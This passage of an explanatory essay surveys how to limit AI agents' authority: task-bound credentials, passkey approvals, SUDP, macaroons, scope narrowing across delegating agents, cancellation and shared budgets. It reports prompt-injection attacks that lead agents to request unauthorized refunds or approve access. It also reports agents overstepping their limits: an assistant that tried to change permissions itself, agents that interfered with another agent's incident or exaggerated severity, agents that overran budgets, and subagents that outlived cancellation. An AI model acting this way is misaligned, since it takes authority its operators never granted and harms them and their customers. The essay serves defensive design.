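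The researchers should also plant misleading instructions in some of the customers' messages. They should count how often the system asks the employee a question, because a system that asks about every second request is leaving the employee to translate the task into permissions. If the restricted agent completes nearly as many requests as the unrestricted one, with few unnecessary permissions, few questions and no permissions granted because of the planted text, the translation works for that kind of task. Today, the system would probably pass for simple refunds but not for open-ended complaints.

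## Whose approval fixes the task?

A refund form can produce an exact permission, but if the request behind it is wrong, the permission will be too. Every task-bound credential depends on someone stating the task. In McGuinness's design, a person logs in and approves the mission, and in PAuth, the user signs the text of the task. The payment service has no other evidence of what the employee wanted, so the approval must be hard to fake or give by accident.

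### What makes an approval count

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, a product leader in enterprise AI, describes a test of his team's assistant, which could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions itself, although nobody had attacked it.

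In the design he recommends, the agent first shows the employee exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action. The record works only once and expires if unused. A different dashboard requires a new confirmation. If the network fails after the system saves the request, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A shop would need something similar, or a lost reply could lead to two refunds.

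Vuppala adds that a confirmation doesn't show that the user approved if the agent can click the approve button itself. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) found that attackers can lead browser agents to approve access that the user never named in the task. For riskier requests, Vuppala therefore wants something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey. A *passkey* is a cryptographic key on the user's device that signs only after the user unlocks it, for example with a fingerprint.

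For the refund, the employee should see "40 euros on order 1182" rather than "the agent wants to use the payment tool". The approval should come from the employee, cover only that refund, and lapse if the agent doesn't use it.

The person also needs the authority to approve the task. In Vuppala's example, the employee can confirm that she wants access to the dashboard, but only a designated approver can grant it. A shop might let any employee refund 40 euros but require a manager's approval for 400. Just before it acts, the system should check that the approver still has that authority.

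### When the gesture is the permission

In 2012, Franziska Roesner and colleagues worked on a similar problem for phones and web browsers. Apps then got their permissions from a list the user accepted at installation, or from a pop-up that interrupted the user. Roesner's team proposed *user-driven access control*, which makes granting a permission part of something the user is already doing.

The operating system supplies special buttons that apps place in their own windows. When the user presses the system's camera button in a photo app, for example, the system gives that app access to the camera without a separate prompt. The system controls how the button looks and accepts only genuine presses, so the app can't disguise the button or press it itself.

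A refund button on the page for order 1182 could work this way if the payment service supplied it. The employee's click would both choose the order and grant permission to refund it, much as handing over one of Hardy's capabilities would.

But people use agents to avoid pressing a button for every step. The employee types one message, and the agent chooses its calls minutes later, when there is no gesture to rely on. Designs for agents therefore tend to require a gesture when the agent proposes a call, which brings back the interruption that Roesner and colleagues wanted to remove.

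### A click in the agent's own window

Many agents already stop and ask a question such as "Refund 40 euros on order 1182?" The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires the agent to link a "yes" in its own interface to a grant that the authorization server has issued, and forbids it to treat the "yes" alone as authorization.

The rule makes sense because the click happens inside the agent's software. The payment service receives only what that software sends, so an attacker who controls the software can report a click that never happened.

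The draft suggests using an existing protocol called CIBA for the confirmation. The agent contacts the authorization server, which sends a notification to the employee's phone. The employee approves or refuses there, and the agent never handles the employee's password or passkey. The server can also decide that a request needs confirmation even if the agent hasn't asked for it. It should then refuse the request or get the employee's approval.

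Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA doesn't fit well when the need for confirmation arises in the middle of a task, and that this may take more design work. The rule also links the confirmation to a grant without requiring the grant to be as narrow as the question. If the employee approves "40 euros on order 1182" and the server issues a token for "create refunds", the agent can follow the rule and still refund 400 euros.

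### SUDP, step by step

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) ties the approval to one exact operation. The name stands for "Secret-Use Delegation Protocol", and the secrets include API keys. An agent that holds the shop's payment key can use it any number of times. SUDP instead gives the key to a *custodian*, a separate program that the language model can't influence. The agent proposes an operation, the user authorizes it, and the custodian carries it out.

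Before any of this, the employee registers a passkey with the custodian. The custodian encrypts the payment key in such a way that opening it takes a value only the passkey can produce. The refund then goes like this:

1. The agent writes its usual call to the payment service but puts a reference where the key would go. The reference gives no access to anything.
2. Software outside the agent turns the call into a fixed description of the operation, *o*. This includes the action, the order, the amount, an expiry time and the number of times the custodian may carry it out.
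3. The custodian generates a random value, *r*, which works once and for only a few minutes. It sends *o* and *r* to the employee's phone.
4. The phone displays the operation, and the employee approves it with the passkey. The passkey signs the value β below and, in the same tap, produces the value that opens the payment key.
5. The phone sends both to the custodian over an encrypted connection.
6. The custodian marks *r* as used, checks the expiry time, calculates β again from the operation it received, and verifies the signature.
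7. The custodian opens the payment key, makes the call, and returns only the result to the agent.

The signed value is

```
β = H(label || r || H(o))
```

where H is a hash function, the label is a fixed piece of text that identifies the purpose of the signature, and the bars join the parts together. If someone changes 40 euros to 400 after the approval, H(*o*) changes, so β changes too and the signature no longer matches. If someone sends the old approval again, the custodian finds that *r* has already been used up.

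Yu and colleagues list seven security properties. They treat the first four in this table as the minimum for solving the problem. The others protect the custodian against stronger attackers.

| Property | What it means for the refund | Does SUDP have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every call traces back to the employee's approval | Yes |
| Operation binding | Approval for 40 euros on order 1182 can't lead to a different call | Yes |
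| Use boundedness | The custodian stays within the number of uses and the expiry time that the employee signed | Yes |
| Confidentiality if the agent is compromised | An attacker who controls the agent doesn't get the payment key | Yes |
| Confidentiality after a storage breach | A thief who copies the custodian's stored data can't read the key | Yes |
| Confidentiality after a memory breach | An attacker who reads the custodian's memory during a call doesn't get the key | Only with special hardware |
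| Forward secrecy after rotation | An old key is useless once the shop has replaced it | Yes, if the payment service lets the shop cancel old keys |

Yu and colleagues prove these results by hand and leave computer-checked proofs for later. They also built a working version, in which a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with the key. Everything ran on one machine with a simulated passkey, and the figures leave out the time a person needs to read and approve. The cryptography clearly adds little delay. The greater demand is on the employee's attention, and the researchers name the size of that demand as an open question.

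The proofs also rest on demanding assumptions. The phone, the passkey and the custodian must be trustworthy. The description must include every detail that affects what the call can do. If it left out the account that receives the refund, for example, an attacker could change that account without affecting the signature. The phone must display the whole description accurately, and the agent must be unable to add details after approval.

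A complete description can still be hard to understand. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token with a custodian, the coding agent could have proposed deleting the volume but not deleted it itself. Someone at PocketOS would have seen the request, but it might have shown an identification number and no sign that the volume held the production database, and they might well have approved it. Yu and colleagues concede that SUDP will carry out a dangerous operation if the user approves an accurate description of it.

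SUDP also allows *standing grants*, which permit any number of uses until they expire. The paper suggests them for low-risk work such as reading an inbox, where users wouldn't tolerate being asked every time. But it defines reusable authority, which SUDP is supposed to withhold from agents, as the ability to cause more than one operation. An agent with a standing grant never holds the key, but it can cause repeated calls until the grant expires, so it has something very close to that authority.

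### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. In a more worrying experiment described in the same post, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

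Anthropic published these results to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Low stakes don't explain the drop during the session, though people who click quickly also get through more requests.

People describe their own habits more favourably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that is true, a system that requests approval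 only for such actions should get better answers than one that requests it for everything.

Reading an approval request carefully doesn't help if the request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

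People also approve actions outside the task when requests are written in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, and every request described the action in ordinary words. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. Approval was highest for calling the airport to confirm a flight (88%) and lowest for posting publicly that the user was travelling (21%).

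For another group, a model approved the actions it classified as safe and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven of the actions outside the task, and participants approved 46.1% of them.

Yan counts these approvals as failures, but some of them may have been changes of mind. A traveller who agrees to a call to the airport may simply like the idea, and it's their trip. That explanation seems weaker for the 35% of the first group who approved letting the agent read recent bank transactions. The same problem arises with the refund at the payment service. If the employee approves a refund of 400 euros on another order halfway through the task, that refund becomes part of the task, and the signature is valid whether the employee considered the request or tapped without paying attention.

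### Approving each call or the whole plan

Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This suggests they read plans more carefully. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the design of the code, and the experiment didn't test whether they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

A plan provides context that a single request lacks. A 400-euro refund on order 2207 looks like any other refund on its own, but it looks odd in a list of steps for dealing with order 1182. A plan also requires the employee's attention only once.

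A plan often can't specify every call. SUDP lets a user approve an ordered list of operations with a single signature over the hash of the whole list. This works if the agent has to look up order 1182, refund 40 euros and send a standard email, but not if the refund amount depends on what the customer wrote. In that case, the employee has to approve a vaguer plan or come back later to approve the amount.

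People may be happy for an agent to come back for approval during a task. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. They also recommend that an agent distinguish between a user rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Otherwise, an employee who refuses a refund on order 2207, meaning to refuse any compensation, might next be asked to send that customer a voucher.

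Asking the employee to approve the plan once, and then each payment separately with a passkey, seems a sensible compromise for the shop. The employee would see two requests for a typical complaint instead of ten, and the second would show the exact order and amount.

### When nobody is there to ask

Suppose a customer emails a complaint at two in the morning, and this triggers the support agent to start work. No employee assigned the task, and customers can't authorize their own refunds. The operator therefore has to approve refunds in advance, with a standing policy such as "refund up to 40 euros, once per order, if the warehouse has recorded the parcel as damaged".

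The AIMS draft (Kasselman et al.) allows an agent to obtain a token on its own behalf. The agent proves its identity with its workload credential, and the authorization server applies the organization's policy. The draft requires that policy to be versioned, reviewable, and able to support consistent decisions.

Another IETF draft concerns programs that can get tokens without a user's direct approval, but it lists cases that may still require explicit consent. These include specific operations an agent performs for a user, and high-risk ones such as payments and deletions. A request that needs consent at night would have to wait until morning. SUDP has the same limitation because its approvals need somebody's passkey, although an employee could sign a standing grant before going home.

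Unlike approvals at runtime, a policy can be written without time pressure and checked by a colleague. But people may still put off the decisions. A third group in Yan's study wrote rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions outside the task. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of those actions, compared with 60% for the people who decided on every action, yet they felt no less in control.

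When nobody is available to answer, an "ask" rule is useless unless the system treats it as a refusal or saves the question for later. Rules that decide without asking can be far too broad. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of its command-line tool had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules cover every program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

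Those users were mostly managing their own work, while Yan's participants were imagining someone else's day. A shop that handles the same complaints every week should be able to write better rules. It should also record which version of the policy allowed each refund and who approved that version, because the log won't name an employee who can explain the refund. The payment service can check a refund made at night only against the policy, because nobody requested that particular refund.

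## Do the limits survive when agents delegate to other agents?

An approved mission limits the agent that receives it. Suppose the shop now splits its support agent into three. A planner receives the employee's message, a reader looks up the order and the customer's complaint, and a payer calls the payment service. The employee deals only with the planner, so the limits on the other two depend on what the planner or its software passes along.

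The planner may leave out a restriction when it hands over the job, as in the invoice example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The same paper also notes that the next agent's credential may identify the software but not the user.

How much the payment service can check depends on the agents' credentials:

| | All three share a service account | Each has its own service account | Each has a narrowed credential for this task |
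|---|---|---|---|
| What the service learns about the caller | It is one of the support agents | It is the payer | It is the payer, working for employee 17 on this mission |
| The reader, misled by the complaint, requests a refund | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| The payer requests 400 euros on order 2207 | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| The payer requests 40 euros on order 1182 | Allow | Allow | Allow |

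Separate accounts help because the reader, the agent most exposed to customers' text, can't pay anyone with its own account. But it can still tell the planner that Finance has approved 400 euros on order 2207. The planner may pass this on to the payer, whose account covers every refund. Nested `act` claims would record that path but wouldn't limit what any agent on it can do. To stop the 400-euro refund, someone has to narrow the credential before the payer gets it, in a way the payer can't undo.

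### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

Narrowing of this kind is called *attenuation*. A well-known way to enforce it is the *macaroon*, a token similar to a web cookie but more flexible, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Macaroons*. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it without contacting the service that issued it, but can't remove any.

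The mechanism is a chain of HMACs. An HMAC is a short code that a program computes from a key and a message. Nobody can compute it without the key or work backward from the code to the key. Here, K is a secret key that only the payment service has:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 5071")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order = 1182")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 40")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "expires 14:10")
```

The payment service issues a macaroon for refunds with the code s0. The shop's software uses s0 as the key to compute s1, which covers the order number, and then uses s1 as the key to compute s2, which covers the amount. The planner receives s2 and the text of both restrictions, but not s0 or s1. When the planner hands the job to the payer, it adds an expiry time and passes on the resulting code, s3.

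To drop the 40-euro limit, the payer would have to compute a code for the expiry time with s1 as the key, and it doesn't have s1. When the payer presents the macaroon, the payment service starts from K, recomputes each code in turn, and compares the last one with s3. It also checks that the call meets every restriction.

This protects the shop from agents further down the chain, but not from the agent that is supposed to narrow the macaroon. If the planner had received s0, an attacker who controlled the planner could have given the payer a macaroon with no restrictions. The order and amount should therefore be in the macaroon before any agent gets it.

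A restriction can also require fresh evidence from another service. The shop could require a statement from the warehouse that the parcel arrived damaged, and the payer couldn't use the macaroon without it. Birgisson and colleagues suggest the same method for revocation, with a service confirming at each use that the credential is still valid.

### Combining two scopes

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives a formal rule for how authority should shrink each time one agent delegates to another. In its system, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), a gateway between the agents and their tools keeps a signed record of the session. The gateway also narrows the authority, so a hijacked planner can't skip that step.

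A scope *S* has four parts: the resources *R*, the kinds of action *A*, the classes of data *D*, and a list *X* of pairs of actions that must not both happen in one session. When the planner delegates to the payer, the gateway combines the planner's scope with the scope that the shop has set for payers in general:

```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
```

The payer gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, but it has to respect the forbidden pairs from either. With small sets, the refund might look like this:

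| | Planner's scope | Scope for payers in general | What this payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Order 1182, payments on 1182, the customer's address | Payments on 1182, payments on 2207, the customer's address | Payments on 1182, the customer's address |
| Actions | Read, refund, email | Refund, email, change payout account | Refund, email |
| Data classes | Order data, payment data | Payment data, card data | Payment data |
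| Forbidden pairs | {read, email} | {refund, change payout account} | Both pairs |

The pair {read, email} matters in the payer's scope even though the payer can't read anything. The gateway compares each action with the history of the whole session, so once the reader has read the order, the pair stops the payer from sending an email. Muruaga notes that an agent automatically satisfies a pair if it lacks one of the actions, but this is true only of the agent's own actions. A programmer who removed such pairs as redundant would remove the protection for sessions in which several agents share the work.

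The payer in this example still has more access than it needs, since it can send email although its job is to pay. The scope also has no field for the amount, so a refund of 400 euros on order 1182 would pass. Muruaga leaves it to other tools to check a call's arguments.

Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach within its remaining damage budget never grows from one agent to the next. The proof assumes that each resource has the same damage score throughout the chain and that each agent inherits the budget use of the agents above it. The set can stay the same, because combining a scope with itself changes nothing, so a payer that receives everything the planner has still satisfies the theorem. Attenuation therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent's authority fits its subtask.

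A second theorem covers the forbidden pairs. If every outcome the shop wants to prevent requires both actions of some pair on the list, the gateway prevents those outcomes by refusing the second action. This assumes that the list is complete and doesn't change during the session. The gateway must also admit actions one at a time, because otherwise two agents could each perform half of a forbidden pair at the same time.

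To test APC without relying on a model's judgement, Muruaga took attacks from public collections and supplied the attacker's call directly, as if the agent had already fallen for the trick:

| Attacks that succeeded | Without APC | With APC |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
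| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The zeros depend heavily on the list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of the data thefts on InjecAgent succeeded again. The direct harm that remained came from single actions within the agent's scope, and the 400-euro refund on order 1182 would be one of these. In a separate test on AgentDojo, APC lowered the share of user tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

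These benchmarks each test a single agent, so they are weak evidence about delegation. Muruaga tested delegation in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all 99 gave the expected result. This shows that the software follows its own rules, but Muruaga designed both the software and the scenarios. One attack got through by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because the gateway keeps a separate history for each session.

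### Harmless permissions that add up

Information from the courier's log can also leak when several agents share the work. The reader agent can read the log but can't contact customers, and the payer agent can email the customer but can't read the log. Neither can leak the van's route alone, but if the reader agent includes the route in a message to the payer agent, the payer agent can put it in an email. The customer could then receive the neighbours' addresses even though attenuation correctly limited each agent's permissions at both handovers.

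APC's forbidden pair {read, email} would stop this, but it would also block every harmless email sent after any reading. If the employee asks for the refund and an explanation by email, the session's declared purpose includes both actions in the pair, which overrides it under Muruaga's rules. The email then goes out with the route in it. Longer forbidden sequences have no such exception, but someone has to think of them in advance.

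Another option is to inspect what the agents pass to one another. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Deny Without Disabling* that this works badly if the inspector looks at one message at a time. In their simplest example, one agent contributes "12", another contributes "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A filter that looks for the complete code finds nothing in either of the first two messages.

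The researchers split protected records among agents in this way and had the last agent propose a forbidden use of the combined records. A checker that examined each piece separately allowed 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while one that examined the pieces together allowed none. Each checker allowed 459 of 480 permitted uses, so the improvement didn't come from blocking everything.

Zhang and colleagues constructed these fragments to isolate the problem, which may be much rarer in ordinary work. When models wrote the messages themselves, the last agent reassembled a forbidden record in only 3 of 60 cases. The joint check must also identify which pieces belong together. When the researchers spread a record over as many agents as possible, the check failed to do this in 19 of 168 cases, and the system let the action proceed. Blocking all such cases would also have stopped some permitted work.

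Some leaks can't be detected even from a complete record of what the agents did in one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that may tell colleagues when someone is free but not why they are busy. Suppose the free slots are the same in two runs, but the assistant offers Tuesday when the busy slots are all ordinary meetings and Wednesday when one of them is a confidential interview. Either offer is fine on its own, so only comparing the two runs reveals that the answer depends on the secret.

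They prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any leak of this kind. The result follows almost directly from defining the leak as a difference between two runs, but it rules out the natural fix of keeping better logs of each run. An organization that wants to detect such leaks has to compare runs or accept false alarms.

Other combined violations show up in a single run. In a live test by Pandey and colleagues, an agent combined permitted actions in ways that exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action fit the task made no measurable difference, while a guard that checked the actions together prevented all of these violations.

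An agent can also harm another agent's work using only the permissions it was given. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) assigned each of two agents its own security incident, under a shared role that let either agent change both incidents. Some agents interfered with the other agent's incident, causing it to miss its deadline in about 15 of 40 runs. Enforcing the assignments blocked all such interference and reduced missed deadlines to at most 1 in 40 runs. But an agent could still push the other incident down the queue by exaggerating the severity of its own. The enforcement didn't detect this because the action was within the agent's assignment.

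The results depended heavily on the model. In a similar test with software releases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs when the agents competed and the prompt listed the action with its payoff. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 refused the same opportunity in all 100 runs. Kanchi argues that shared roles persist because real organizations can't issue permissions for every ticket. That seems too pessimistic, since Kanchi's own monitor enforced a record of who was responsible for which incident, and McGuinness's missions would put a similar record into the token.

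### What common frameworks provide

A shop that builds its three agents with a popular framework gets very little of this by default. *Delegation Without Trust* starts from the assumption that an attacker may control everything the model produces, and derives eight requirements for delegation. It then examines LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, and the authorization rules of MCP:

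| Requirement | What it means for the refund | The three frameworks | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The payer's authority traces back to the employee | No | Partly |
| Attenuation | Each handover can only narrow the authority | No | No |
| Binding to the holder | A stolen token doesn't work elsewhere | No | Partly |
| Short lifetime | The token soon expires | No | Yes |
| Rotation | The system replaces keys automatically | No | Partly |
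| Revocation | A withdrawal reaches every service that checks tokens | No | Partly |
| Audit | Nobody can alter the log unnoticed | No | No |
| Enforcement outside the model | The agent can't approve its own calls | No | Partly |

The evidence differs by column. For LangGraph, the researchers ran a real program with a scripted agent instead of a language model, and its out-of-scope calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen they read the code that executes tools, and for MCP they read the specification. These methods are reasonable for finding out what a framework provides by default, and none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system. The MCP ratings are less certain, because a second table in the paper rates MCP differently on rotation, revocation and audit.

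That second table compares nine standards and token designs, including OAuth token exchange, SPIFFE and macaroons. None of them meets all eight requirements. For example, macaroons cover attenuation but not key rotation, and SPIFFE does the reverse. According to *Delegation Without Trust*, no standard profile yet combines these designs so that each agent in a chain receives a token that is narrower, short-lived, tied to that agent, and subject to checks outside the model.

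The researchers built a small broker that does combine them. It resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked subagent could perform 1.5 actions on average with the broker, compared with all 8,100 when every agent shared one broad token. Because 8,100 is the total number of actions in the simulated environment, the ratio depends on how large that environment is. The useful result is that the average with the broker depends on the subtask, not on how many tools the company has. An "action" here is a tool paired with a resource, which again leaves out the amount of the refund.

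Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that meets the same requirements by other means. They haven't yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model.

### Cancelling a task that has spread

The employee settles the complaint by phone and cancels the task. The planner stops. What happens to the payer?

Quite possibly nothing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of subagents that keep running invisibly after someone has terminated their supervisor. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) recognizes this as a forty-year-old problem from remote procedure calls, in which one computer asks another to do some work and then disappears. *Airlock* (2026) compares what four current frameworks do:

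| Framework | Can the operator stop the work? | What continues anyway |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Yes, by cancelling a run or stopping the runtime | The current message, and tools that can't be interrupted |
| CrewAI | No, there are only limits on time and number of steps | Work continues until it reaches a limit |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, if the run streams its results | Tools that can't be interrupted |
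| Semantic Kernel | Yes, through an experimental feature | Agents that have already received their messages |

Cancelling a task through a protocol doesn't guarantee that it stops. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, note that both MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, treat cancellation as a request. They describe a case where an operator does everything right. The controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the original token, and sees the local process exit, but a worker on another machine picks up a message that was already queued and completes the job.

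They therefore put the final check at the services that carry out the work. The system first records that the task's authority has ended, so nobody can issue new credentials under it. Every service that could still act for the task then installs a *fence*, a rule that rejects anything arriving under the old authority. Finally, the system accounts for every message that was in transit. If it can't, it reports the result as indeterminate instead of assuming the work has stopped.

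In Zhu and Wang's tests, a late action succeeded in both runs that used only cancellation and in a run that ended the task's authority without fences. It failed in both runs with fences. These were simulations without real providers, but they show that the payment service must receive notice of the cancellation. With a mission reference in the payer's token, the service could reject only the cancelled refund.

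The effect of cancelling depends on how far the work has got. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access prevents future reads, but cancelling a request already submitted needs the cooperation of the service that received it. Information that has reached someone can't be called back.

Another complication arises if two planners use the same payer, one for this complaint and one for a product recall. Cancelling the complaint by disabling everything below its planner would also stop the recall refunds. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that withdrawing a delegation should disable only the agents that no other valid chain of delegation still reaches:

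```
disabled agents = reachable before the withdrawal
                  minus reachable after it
```

In a replay of 25 combinations of workflow and input built with LangGraph, 13 had at least one agent with several delegators. The rule kept every shared agent that still had another valid delegator, whereas a simple cascade would have disabled them all. The order of processing matters too. If the shop withdraws both planners' delegations at once, but its software evaluates each withdrawal as if the other hadn't happened, each check will wrongly count the other planner as a remaining delegator for the payer.

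Liu and colleagues determine which agents stay authorized, but not which of their jobs do. The payer can keep working on the recall, but it must not use the recall's authority to finish the cancelled refund. Zhu and Wang address this by tying each job to the authority that supports it. If that authority is cancelled, the job may continue only if the system explicitly moves it to another authority that is sufficient by itself.

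### One budget, several spenders

Copies of a token are harder to control than a single token. Suppose the employee approves one refund, and the planner gives the same narrowed credential to two payers to save time. Each payer stays within its limit by making one refund, but the customer gets two, for a total of 80 euros. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with two agents that may each buy one item when the user wanted only one. A macaroon can carry the words "one refund", but its chain of codes doesn't show whether someone has already used another copy.

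Muruaga's first theorem doesn't settle this either, because it compares an agent with the one above it and not with its siblings. The shop needs a single count that the agents don't keep themselves. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) reports a test in which a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a budget of 20 commands. They exceeded it in all five runs, typically using about three times the budget. When Heng showed them the running total, they still exceeded it in four of five runs. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, they never exceeded it. Five runs per condition is very few, but a model can't exceed a limit enforced by a counter it doesn't control.

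Another way is to divide the budget in advance. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overspending, demonstrates this in the programming language Rust. Splitting a budget uses up the original, and the compiler rejects code that would let a planner spend what it has already given away. This works inside one program, but payments usually involve several machines and a network that sometimes fails.

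Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how a carefully divided budget can still fail. Adapted to the shop, the employee has approved two refunds and the planner has given one to each payer:

1. Payer B makes its refund.
2. Payer A sends its request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The planner's software decides that A has crashed and takes back A's unused refund.
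4. It gives that refund to B, which pays a second customer.
5. A's original request goes through.

The shop has now paid three refunds when the limit was two. The mistake was in the third step, because a refund can go through even if no reply arrives. In Zhu and Wang's design, A's refund stays reserved until the payment service confirms that it has gone through or proves that it never will. If the service can do neither, the system writes the refund off and nobody can use it again.

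The drawback is that some approved money may go unused. Zhu and Wang also prove that an unassigned refund can't safely remain available to payers that have lost contact with each other, because each might pay it. Their guarantee requires every payment to pass through a gateway that keeps durable records, and their experiments used only two processes and a local database. For a 40-euro refund, the shop may prefer a simpler rule at the payment service, such as one refund per order.

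### Chains between companies

So far the shop has controlled every agent. If the payer instead belongs to an outside payment company, that company can't see whether the shop's gateway narrows and logs everything correctly. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) treats controlling one's own agents and giving another organization grounds to rely on them as different requirements.

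The payment company needs evidence that someone with authority approved the refund, that the planner was allowed to delegate it, and that the approval still holds. The paper proposes an envelope for each delegated action, with a fixed part that identifies the task and the parties. Separate services then add signed statements about who granted the authority, what happened, and whether anything has changed. The envelope is more trustworthy than a single assurance from the shop, but someone at the payment company still has to decide whose signatures to accept.

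Whether the payment company can verify a macaroon's restrictions depends on who issued it. If the company issued the macaroon itself, it can verify every restriction the shop added, and the 40-euro limit still applies. It can't verify a macaroon that the shop issued, because only the holder of the original key can recompute the codes. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this problem.

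A different approach keeps each delegation in a central record. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that an OAuth token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, while agents keep delegating as they work. They treat delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds", which an authorization system checks again at each request. Within one company, this makes changes take effect quickly. Between companies, both have to agree on who runs the system and respond to its queries even when the other's network is down.

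Cancellation is harder still. Liu and colleagues point out that systems such as OAuth and Kubernetes revoke access only within their own domain, so a cancellation at the shop can miss an agent at the payment company. Their own method lets the company verify a revocation from signed records without asking a central server, but it relies on other systems to deliver the revocation. The two companies can also both report that no work is outstanding when some remains. In an example from Zhu and Wang, one provider reports nothing outstanding just before it sends a message, and another reports the same just before it receives that message.

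Many services require no authentication, so narrowing an agent's credential does not limit what it can do there. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey of 7,973 public MCP servers in which more than 40% offered their tools without any authentication.

### An experiment with a hijacked agent in every position

To settle the question, researchers would need to combine what these studies tested separately. They could take a few hundred tasks that require at least three agents, run them in common frameworks with live models, and place one agent at another company. They would then replace the planner, reader and payer, one at a time, with an attacker-controlled program. In some runs they would also cancel the task halfway, drop replies from the payment service, or let two payers work at once.

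They should judge the results by what happened to the money and the data, because every call in the log can be valid even when the outcome is wrong. If the payer is hijacked, nothing should happen beyond the subtask the planner gave it, and if the planner is hijacked, nothing should happen beyond what the employee approved. No new refund should go through once the payment service has confirmed a cancellation, the total should never exceed the budget, and no combination of agents should release data the task didn't permit. The agents should also finish nearly as many tasks as they do with a shared service account, since otherwise the system could pass by refusing everything.

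On present evidence, a well-built system would probably pass the narrowing and counting tests inside one company, because ordinary software can do both exactly. It would be more likely to fail when agents combine information or when a cancellation has to reach another company. If it also passed those tests against attackers who knew how it worked, we could say that the limits survive delegation.
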